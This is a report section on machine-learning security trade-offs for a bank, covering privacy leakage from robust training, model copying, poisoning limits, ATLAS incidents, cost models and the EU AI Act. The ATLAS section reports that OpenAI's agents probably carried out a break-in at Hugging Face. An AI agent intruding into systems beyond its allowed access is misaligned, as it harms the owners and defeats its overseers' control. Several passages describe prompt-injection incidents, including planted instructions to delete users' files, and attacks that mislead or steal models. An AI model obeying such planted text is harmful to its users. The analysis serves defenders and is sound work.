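### Why robust training exposes its training records

Song, Shokri and Mittal tested six robust training methods in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (2019). Three were forms of adversarial training and three were forms of verifiable training, which calculates a proven upper bound on the loss that any permitted change to an input could cause and trains the model to reduce that bound.

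The researchers measured how often a membership attack correctly identified whether a picture came from the training data, when half the pictures did. They converted this accuracy into an advantage over guessing, 2 × (accuracy − 0.5), which is 0% for a coin toss and 100% for a perfect attack. The table gives the advantage against the most exposed model of each kind. Yale Face contains 2,414 photographs of 38 people, and Fashion-MNIST contains 70,000 small pictures of clothes.

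| Data | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Verifiable training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yale Face | 11.70% | 37.66% | 52.10% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 14.24% | 28.98% | 5.34% |
| CIFAR-10 | 14.86% | 51.34% | Not tested on the full data |

The largest increase, from 11.70% to 52.10%, is about 4.5-fold. Adversarial training alone increased the advantage by up to 3.5 times.

Robust training keeps the model's answer stable when a training record is slightly altered, but much of this stability does not carry over to new records. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained model correctly labelled 96% of its training pictures under attack, but only 47% of new ones. A spy can therefore guess whether a picture was in the training data by altering it and checking whether the model still labels it correctly. He would be right about 75% of the time. The same test on the ordinary model, using unaltered pictures,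 would be right about 52% of the time.

Further experiments support this explanation. The attack's accuracy rose from 67% to 76% as the training budget increased from 2/255 to 8/255. Song and colleagues also removed 60 pictures from the training data, ten at a time, and retrained the models. The robust model's confidence on the removed pictures changed more than the ordinary model's.

Verifiable training did not increase leakage on Fashion-MNIST, probably because the resulting models fitted even their training data poorly. When the researchers applied one of these methods to a fifth of CIFAR-10, which the model could fit, the attack's accuracy rose from 71.5% to as much as 78.5%. Adversarial training also roughly doubled the attacker's advantage on smartphone sensor readings, which are tables of numbers, like the bank's payments, rather than images.

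Robustness and privacy may not have to conflict. Song and colleagues added a penalty for differences between the model's outputs on ordinary and altered pictures. On Fashion-MNIST, the penalty reduced the privacy attack's accuracy from 64.5% to 51.5% and raised robust accuracy on new pictures from 68.1% to 78.7%, but ordinary accuracy fell from 90.9% to 87.0%. On Yale Face the penalty helped less, and the attacker's advantage was still more than twice as large as against the ordinary model. The researchers left open whether better training methods could remove the conflict.

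The 4.5-fold figure measures average accuracy rather than success at a low false-positive rate, so the bank cannot use it to estimate how many customers a spy could identify with confidence. The figure also comes from a model trained on only 1,900 photographs. But the increase appeared with several methods and kinds of data, so the bank should test any robust model with a membership attack before releasing it.

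Filtering out some training records can also expose others. Duddu and colleagues cite evidence that if a developer removes the unusual records a model has memorised and retrains the model, it memorises others that were previously less exposed.

### Are robust models easier to copy?

In *Careful What You Wish For*, Khaled, Nicolescu and Gohring de Magalhães (2022) copied ordinary and adversarially trained image classifiers. They sent each model unrelated pictures, such as general ImageNet photographs for a classifier of house numbers, and recorded the probabilities it returned. They then trained a network of a different design on the pictures and probabilities.

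With 15,000 queries, the copy of the ordinary house-number model agreed with the original on 57.5% of test pictures, while copies of eight adversarially trained models agreed with their originals on 59.7% to 65.8%. With 50,000 queries, the difference almost disappeared, at 84.8% for the ordinary model and 84.6% to 87.4% for the others. Across all the experiments, copies of adversarially trained models reportedly reached up to 1.2 times the accuracy and agreement of copies of ordinary models, with less than three-quarters of the queries.

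Duddu and colleagues suggest that this happens because a robust model gives the same answer to neighbouring inputs, so the copier learns about a larger region from each answer. The copies also had much of the original's robustness, although their makers had not trained them against attacks. A competitor who steals such a model therefore gets a benefit that took the owner a great deal of extra computation to produce.

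This evidence is weaker than the evidence on membership inference. Khaled and colleagues prepared the altered pictures in advance and added them to the training data, whereas full adversarial training searches for new changes at every step. Their robust house-number models were slightly more accurate than the ordinary one on unaltered pictures, which is unusual for strong adversarial training. Two rows of their results contain the same four figures, which looks like a copying mistake. The attacker in their experiments saw full probabilities, while the bank's customers see only approvals and refusals. The bank has some reason to expect adversarial training to help the spy, but not by much if he can make many queries.

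### Does differential privacy make a model more or less robust?

Differentially private training limits the size of each record's gradient and adds noise, and researchers disagree about how this affects evasion. Duddu and colleagues cite experiments in which it made the loss less smooth and left training records closer to the boundary between two answers, so that a smaller change could flip the answer. Some of these models seemed robust only because their gradients had become useless to an attacker, and attacks that did not use gradients still worked. Bu and Zhang (2023) found that privately trained models can be robust if the developer chooses suitable settings.

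The bank should therefore not expect private training to stop the thief, and should test a private model with attacks that don't need gradients.

Part of the confusion comes from another use of the same mathematics, in which a developer treats a picture as the dataset and its pixels as the records. Adding noise to the pixels then ensures that a small change to them hardly alters the probability of each answer. This gives a certificate against evasion, much as randomized smoothing does. The noise hides changes to a picture, but it doesn't hide whether a customer's data was used in training. Song and colleagues tested a method of this kind and found that it made membership inference more accurate.

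### Overfitting and memorization

Duddu and colleagues looked for a common cause of these side effects and proposed two, overfitting and memorization. A model overfits if it does better on its training data than on new data. Memorization concerns a single record *i*, with features *x* and label *y*:

mem(*i*) = Pr[*f*(*x*) = *y* after training with *i*] − Pr[*f*(*x*) = *y* after training without *i*].

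Suppose 98% of models trained with an unusual borrower's record correctly predict whether she will repay, compared with 60% of those trained without it. Her memorization score is the difference, 0.38.

The framework connects defences and attacks through factors that influence overfitting or memorization, such as model size, the amount of training data, and how differently the model treats records inside and outside that data. If a defence increases a factor that also helps an attack, the framework predicts that the defence will make the attack easier. Adversarial training increases the difference in how the model treats training records and other records, and membership inference depends on that difference. The framework therefore predicts that adversarial training will make membership inference easier, which is the effect Song and colleagues measured.

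However, the factors often imply opposite effects. Adversarial training and membership inference share six factors, and four of them imply less leakage. The framework correctly predicts more leakage only because Duddu and colleagues treat the difference between training records and other records as decisive for this kind of attack. They acknowledge that such choices require expert knowledge. Adversarial training and model copying share only one factor, the size of the model, and it leads to the wrong prediction. Duddu and colleagues list this among the cases their method does not cover.

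Duddu and colleagues' framework agrees with most of the research they surveyed, but they built it from that research. Their tests of two new predictions were fairer, although they chose those predictions partly because they already had the code.

One paper predicted that training a model to treat demographic groups alike would make it harder to reconstruct people's records from its outputs, but only when each record has few features. It tested this on the task of predicting from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000. With ten features, the attacker's reconstruction error rose from 0.85 to 0.95, as predicted, while the model's accuracy fell from 84.4% to 78.0%. With 20 or 30 features, there was hardly any difference. But the attacker was reconstructing records that someone had submitted to the model, not records from its training data, so the test provides little evidence about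 memorization.

Their second prediction was that explanations of a model's answers would reveal general properties of its training data. They trained models on census data with different shares of women and gave an attacker only the explanations, which showed how much each feature had influenced an answer. The attacker correctly told a 10% share from a 50% share 65% to 81% of the time with 15 features, but only 50% to 60% of the time with 35. Larger models leaked more, as the researchers had also predicted. Because they compared the attack with guessing, and not with an attack that used the model's answers, their result doesn't show whether publishing explanations reveals more than the answers already do.

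Both predictions held, but neither concerns a defence in the table. Later work has done more to make the framework testable than to confirm it. *AMULET* (Waheed, Duddu and Szyller, 2025) presents a software library for measuring how defences affect risks they were not designed for. One experiment measures how private training affects a backdoor in a language model with three billion parameters. Waheed, Duddu and Szyller, two of whom helped create the framework, still write that its factors have not been comprehensively evaluated. A developer can reasonably use the framework to choose which side effects to test for, but not as a substitute for testing.

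### How far differential privacy limits poisoning

Differential privacy also limits poisoning, because a poisoned record has no more influence than any other. Let *D*₀ be the clean training data and *D*ₖ the same data after the rival has added *k* records. Each added record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, so *k* records can multiply it by at most e^ε × e^ε × …, *k* times over. For any set of models *S*, and with negligible δ,

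Pr[*A*(*D*ₖ) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^(*k*ε) × Pr[*A*(*D*₀) ∈ *S*].

Let *S* be the set of models that block a particular honest payment, and suppose that training on clean data produces a model in *S* 1% of the time. The table shows the highest the rival can raise this probability, whatever the poisoned records contain.

| Poisoned records | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 | ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% | 2.7% | 7.4% |
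| 2 | 1.2% | 7.4% | 54.6% |
| 4 | 1.5% | 54.6% | No useful limit |
| 10 | 2.7% | No useful limit | No useful limit |
| 40 | 54.6% | No useful limit | No useful limit |
| 50 | No useful limit | No useful limit | No useful limit |

The limit depends on *k* multiplied by ε, so keeping the same protection against ten times as many poisoned records requires an ε one-tenth the size. Against 1,000 records, ε would have to be below about 0.005, and the noise would probably make the model useless. At VaultGemma's ε of 2, the guarantee covers at most two poisoned sequences, far fewer than the 250 documents that planted a backdoor in Souly's experiment.

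The bank can get a better limit by treating all of an account's payments as one record, as it should for privacy anyway. The rival's 500 accounts would then count as 500 records, however many payments they made, but that is still far too many for the limit to be useful. Partition voting offers a stronger guarantee, since a lead of 60 votes is certain to survive 29 inserted records, but it gives no guarantee of privacy.

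Private training may resist more poisoning in practice than the proof guarantees. Duddu and colleagues cite studies that found this, with the explanation that limiting the length of each gradient also limits the effect of a poisoned record. They also cite later work that attributed the improvement to the choice of settings, and conclude that the cause needs more investigation.

### Watermarks and the defences that erase them

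Some owners watermark a model by planting odd records with chosen labels in its training data, then later testing whether a suspect model gives those records the same labels. This in effect poisons the owner's own model, and it works only if the model memorises a few planted records, which is the same weakness that an attacker's poisoning depends on. Duddu and colleagues also expect such watermarks to increase data leakage, because attackers have planted mislabelled records to make other people's records easier to infer. They base this on the similarity between the two techniques, not on tests of watermarks.

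Differential privacy limits the effect of an owner's watermark records just as it limits the effect of poisoned ones. If a model trained without the watermark has a one-in-a-million chance of passing the ownership test, then at ε = 1, planting ten records can raise that chance to at most 2.2%, so the watermark will almost certainly fail. The guarantee does not rule out success with 100 records, but the owner would then have to teach the model 100 wrong answers.

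*Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* (2024) cites evidence that watermarking can conflict with adversarial training and with differential privacy. Adversarial training also weakens fingerprints made of altered inputs, because fewer such inputs fool a robust model.

The bank can avoid some of these conflicts because it has more than one model. Its fraud model has to withstand the thief, so adversarial training is worth considering there. Its loan model is trained on more sensitive records, and few people would gain by making tiny changes to a loan record, so the bank could train that model with differential privacy and without adversarial training.

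## How often do these attacks happen, and when is a robust model worth its cost?

Adversarial training would probably make the bank's fraud model better at catching disguised payments and slightly worse at catching ordinary fraud. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how many thieves disguise their payments, which banks don't disclose. The best public evidence on attacks outside the laboratory is a collection of case studies.

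### What the ATLAS catalogue records

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), the catalogue that includes the Chinese tax fraud, marks each case study as an incident or an exercise. MITRE (2024) uses "exercise" for demonstrations on real systems and for red teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. Of the first 68 case studies in the July 2026 version, 50 are exercises and 18 are incidents. One of the 18 incidents had no hostile attacker. Researchers discovered that anybody could register for access to the source code of Clearview AI, a face-recognition company.

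The table sorts the 18 incidents by what happened.

| What happened | Incidents | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion, stolen passwords or malicious software | 8 | Criminals used stolen passwords to run language models at other people's expense |
| Attempts to make a model misjudge an input | 5 | A man in wigs passed an identity check |
| Corruption of data that a model may learn from | 2 | Twitter users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to write abuse |
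| Malware that used a language model as a tool | 2 | A Russian group's malware asked a model for commands to run |
| Copying a model through its answers | 1 | The distillation campaigns that Anthropic alleged |

The largest group is ordinary computer crime. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), its own agents probably carried out the July break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts shared models. Making a model robust to altered inputs does not stop intrusions into the infrastructure around it.

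The five attempts to mislead a model through its inputs are closer to what robustness research studies, but few resemble its experiments. The man in wigs filed at least 180 false unemployment claims in California between October 2020 and December 2021 and collected at least $3.4 million. He put photographs of himself on forged driving licences in other people's names, then wore the same wig for the selfie that the identity service ID.me compared with each licence. As in the tax fraud, the faces did match, so a more robust model would not have helped; the service needed a better way to recognise forged licences.

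In another case, criminals altered company logos by hand on fake login pages. This is the only one of the five cases in which the attackers made the kind of change that adversarial training might cover. The altered logos fooled the model that looked for imitated brands, but other parts of the same detector still flagged the pages. The other cases are the tax fraud, a tool for sale to criminals that makes fake identity documents and selfie videos, and a piece of malware containing an instruction to any language model that examined it. The instruction failed on the models that the security firm Check Point tried.

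That malware is one of only two incidents involving prompt injection. In the other, in July 2025, somebody inserted instructions to delete users' files into an official release of Amazon's coding assistant, but a programming error prevented the instructions from running. Researchers have demonstrated successful prompt injections against assistants from Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and others. There may be few known incidents because criminals still find other methods easier, or because nobody has noticed or reported their successful attacks.

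The catalogue had 32 case studies in April 2025, including nine incidents, and gained at least 36 more by July 2026, also including nine incidents. MITRE (2026) describes efforts to expand the catalogue and speed up its reporting, so this growth does not show that attacks doubled. ATLAS also links some cases to the AI Incident Database, which collects all kinds of harm from AI, including accidents. Neither collection can provide a rate of attack, because neither records how many systems were in use or how many attacks failed unnoticed.

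### Why victims say little

A bank may not know that it has suffered an evasion attack. If a thief hides his connection and lowers the amount until a payment passes, the bank records the payment like any other fraud that the model missed. The customer complains, the bank refunds her, and an investigator labels the payment as fraud, all without anyone needing to ask whether the thief chose the amount to get past the model.

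A bank that does discover an attack has reasons to keep quiet. A public account could worry customers and show other thieves what works, and most of the benefit would go to competitors, who could then fix the same weakness.

The ATLAS incidents fit this explanation. Companies whose own products were involved reported about a third of them. Security firms reported most of the others, and they have the opposite incentive, since discovering a new kind of attack is good publicity. None of the 18 has a bank as its named target, although banks are among the most obvious targets for fraud. MITRE is trying to build secure ways for organisations to share incidents, which might reveal some of the missing cases.

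Surveys suggest that many companies were also not looking for attacks. In a 2020 study at Microsoft, Siva Kumar and colleagues questioned 28 companies in 11 industries. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* reports that only six were ready to assign staff to building robust models. It also cites a 2021 study, *"I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Systems"*, and a 2022 study as evidence that most practitioners were completely unfamiliar with adversarial machine learning. The three studies help explain why the older record is so thin, but they predate ChatGPT and are a poor guide to what companies know now.

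### The case against robust models

*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2023) argues that most organisations should make their models as accurate as possible and deal with attackers in other ways. It starts by comparing costs.

Let *A* be the accuracy of an ordinary model, *z* the accuracy that a robust model gives up, and *p* the share of inputs that are attacks. Raff and his co-authors assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, while the robust model makes errors on attacks only as often as on other inputs. If every error costs *c*, the expected cost per input is

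ordinary model: *c*(1 − *A* + *Ap*)

robust model: *c*(1 − *A* + *z*).

The robust model is therefore worth using only if *z* is less than *Ap*. If the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, the robust model's accuracy can be at most 0.95 percentage points lower. The most robust CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench is 5.9 points less accurate than the best ordinary model, so by this formula it would be worth using only if about 6% of all pictures were attacks. The real threshold is higher, because the robust model misclassifies a quarter of attacked pictures.

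Robust training also costs more. If the extra cost is *D* per input, the robust model pays for itself only when

*c* > *D* / (*Ap* − *z*).

If *z* is larger than *Ap*, a robust model isn't worth using, however much an error costs. Raff and colleagues put the extra computation at 100 to more than 1,000 times that of ordinary training. This looks too high for standard adversarial training, since Bartoldson and colleagues found that each training step takes about nine times as much computation with a ten-step attack. Raff and colleagues also write that a robust model helps most when the ordinary model is least accurate, but their formula implies the opposite, because the saving, *c*(*Ap* − *z*), grows with *A*.

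They also argue that *p* is usually small. They consider white-box attacks impractical, because someone with that much access normally has an easier way to do harm. An intruder who wants to change a hospital patient's diagnosis, for example, can edit the medical record instead of computing a change to the scan. They call poisoning unrealistic, and think existing tools such as differential privacy can largely deal with leaks. They accept that evasion by outsiders is realistic, but cite tests in which attackers with imperfect knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for white-box attackers.

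They recommend cheaper measures to make attacks rarer still. A company can cryptographically sign each training record and its label. A signature, like the fingerprints for web pictures, reveals changes made after signing but not poison that was already there, such as the rival's false complaints. A company can also require customers to identify themselves before using a model, or retrain the model often enough that an attack soon stops working.

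Raff and colleagues applied this reasoning to eight published cases, most of them from ATLAS. They described robust machine learning as one of the few workable remedies in only one case, the Cylance malware detector, which customers ran on their own computers, where anyone could study it. After testing deployed systems, Evtimov and colleagues reached a compatible conclusion. They judged crude attacks more likely than carefully computed ones and just as hard to defend against, and warned that known defences offer no guarantees against the most likely attacks.

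However, Raff and colleagues make exceptions for governments and their suppliers, for organisations where a successful attack would pay very well, and for companies whose models become part of other companies' products. They advise these organisations, which explicitly include banks, to find out which of their models are most exposed, make those more robust, and improve the procedures around them. They advise other companies to keep robustness in their long-term plans, because once ordinary security problems are fixed, the model may become the easiest thing left to attack.

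### Where the argument is weakest

The strongest objection is that automation could raise *p* by reducing the effort an attacker has to weigh against the reward. In 2023, finding a weakness in a model usually took an expert's time. Language models have since broken published image defences in *AutoAdvExBench* and found new prompt injections for OpenAI and Google. A thief could use such a system without understanding it, just as a buyer of the identity-fraud tool in ATLAS doesn't need to know how to fake a video. However, MITRE's summaries of the 18 incidents contain no mention of an automated search for inputs that fool a model, so the evidence for this objection still comes from researchers and developers.

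White-box attacks are more practical against systems built on open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters. If the bank built its chat assistant on one, an attacker could download the same model and practise on it for months, without any query limit or risk of detection. The attacker would still have to guess the instructions and tools the bank had given it.

An attacker can sometimes get the parameters even if the developer has not published them. In a 2025 exercise listed by MITRE, the security firm Skyld recovered models from the Google Photos app for Android, including some that were encrypted. The phone has to decrypt a model before it can run it, so encryption alone cannot keep the model from the phone's owner. Raff and colleagues accept that robustness matters when a company gives its model to users in this way.

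Some of their alternatives also depend on human attention. One of their eight cases is a printed pattern on a hat that stops a face-recognition system from identifying the wearer. They point out that such an obvious pattern may attract more scrutiny than the face would have. This is reasonable at a staffed entrance, but nobody watches most card payments, and an agent can approve an invoice before anyone reads it. The fewer decisions people check, the more damage a model's mistakes can do. A payment limit written in ordinary code also works without a person, though, so a robust model is not the only answer.

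Two of their other estimates now look too low. They thought stealing a model made little sense because the thief could more easily build his own, but American developers now allege large-scale copying. They put the probability of poisoning near zero, two years before Souly's experiment planted a backdoor with 250 documents. Neither development strengthens the case for robust models much, since strict robustness doesn't prevent copying or poisoning.

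### A year's costs at the bank

Raff and colleagues acknowledge that an adversarial error can cost far more than an ordinary one. The cost also depends on the type of error, because the bank loses money when it misses a fraud, whereas a false alarm mainly wastes time. Comparing costs in dollars is therefore more useful than comparing accuracy.

Suppose each missed fraud costs the bank $200 and each false alarm costs $10 in staff time and lost goodwill. As in the false-alarm example, there are a million payments and 500 frauds a day. The figures below are invented, though the small loss on undisguised fraud is in line with the 4% to 7% that Melo and colleagues measured.

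| | Ordinary model | Robust model |
|---|---|---|
| Undisguised frauds caught | 80% | 76% |
| Disguised frauds caught | 20% | 56% |
| Honest payments flagged | 0.20% | 0.21% |
| Extra computing and engineers | None | $1,000 a day |

Let *q* be the share of frauds that thieves disguise. Each day, the robust model catches 180*q* more disguised frauds and 20(1 − *q*) fewer undisguised ones. It also raises about 100 more false alarms, which cost $1,000. The bank's daily saving in dollars is

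200 × [180*q* − 20(1 − *q*)] − 1,000 − 1,000 = 40,000*q* − 6,000.

This is zero when *q* is 15%. Over a year, the result looks like this:

| Share of frauds disguised | Disguised fraud prevented | Undisguised fraud missed | False alarms | Computing and engineers | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $657,000 | $1,387,000 | $365,000 | $365,000 | −$1,460,000 |
| 15% | $1,971,000 | $1,241,000 | $365,000 | $365,000 | $0 |
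| 40% | $5,256,000 | $876,000 | $365,000 | $365,000 | +$3,650,000 |

At 15%, the robust model catches ten more frauds a day than the ordinary one but flags 100 more honest payments, so it makes about 90 more mistakes. It still saves the bank $1,000 a day before the cost of computing and engineers, although the bank would reject it if it compared the models on accuracy alone.

The break-even point depends on how much the bank loses to each disguised fraud. If thieves disguise mainly large payments, so that each one costs the bank $600, the robust model pays for itself once about 5% of frauds are disguised. If a spending limit on new devices instead cuts the loss to $100, the break-even point rises to about 27%. The bank should therefore work out how much cheap limits would save before it pays for adversarial training.

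These sums treat *q* as fixed, but thieves will copy a disguise that works. If a new tool raised *q* from 5% to 40%, the robust model would go from losing the bank $1.5 million a year to saving it $3.7 million. A bank that waited for proof of the change would bear the extra losses while it built and tested the model, so it has a reason to develop a robust version early, even if it doesn't use it yet.

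The bank also has to estimate *q*. Raff and colleagues recommend checking a random sample of the model's decisions to put an upper limit on how common attacks are. If 3,000 random checks find no attack, the bank can be about 95% confident that attacks make up less than 0.1% of payments. But at the break-even point, only 75 payments in a million are disguised frauds. Ruling out that rate would take about 40,000 checks that find no attack, or 16 days' work for investigators who can review 2,500 payments a day. The bank would learn more by checking how many of the frauds that customers report came from new devices through hidden connections or fell just below the model's threshold.

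### What the EU's AI Act requires

For some systems, the law limits how far a company can decide on cost alone. Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to have appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. In the Act, "robustness" mainly means resistance to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Attacks come under cybersecurity, where the Act requires these systems to resist attempts by unauthorised outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting their vulnerabilities.

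Article 15 of the EU AI Act lists data poisoning, model poisoning (tampering with pre-trained components), adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and model flaws. Providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to these "where appropriate", and their technical solutions must suit the circumstances and the risks. The article does not set a minimum robust accuracy or require adversarial training. A provider could therefore argue that input checks, limits and monitoring are enough for a particular system, but would need evidence.

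The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing people's creditworthiness but excludes detecting financial fraud. Article 15 would therefore probably apply to the bank's loan model but not to its payment model, even though thieves have the most reason to deceive the payment model.

These duties do not apply yet. An amending law in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). For the listed uses, such as credit assessment, the date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws, such as machinery, it moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

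Technical standards are supposed to turn Article 15's general wording into specific requirements. If a provider follows a harmonised standard (one the EU has formally recognised for this purpose), its system is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. The European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to deliver the standards by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. The cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, was still a draft in November 2025, when the Commission proposed the postponement, partly because of such delays. Without a recognised standard, a bank has to choose its own attacks, limits and pass marks for the loan model, and be ready to defend them to a regulator.
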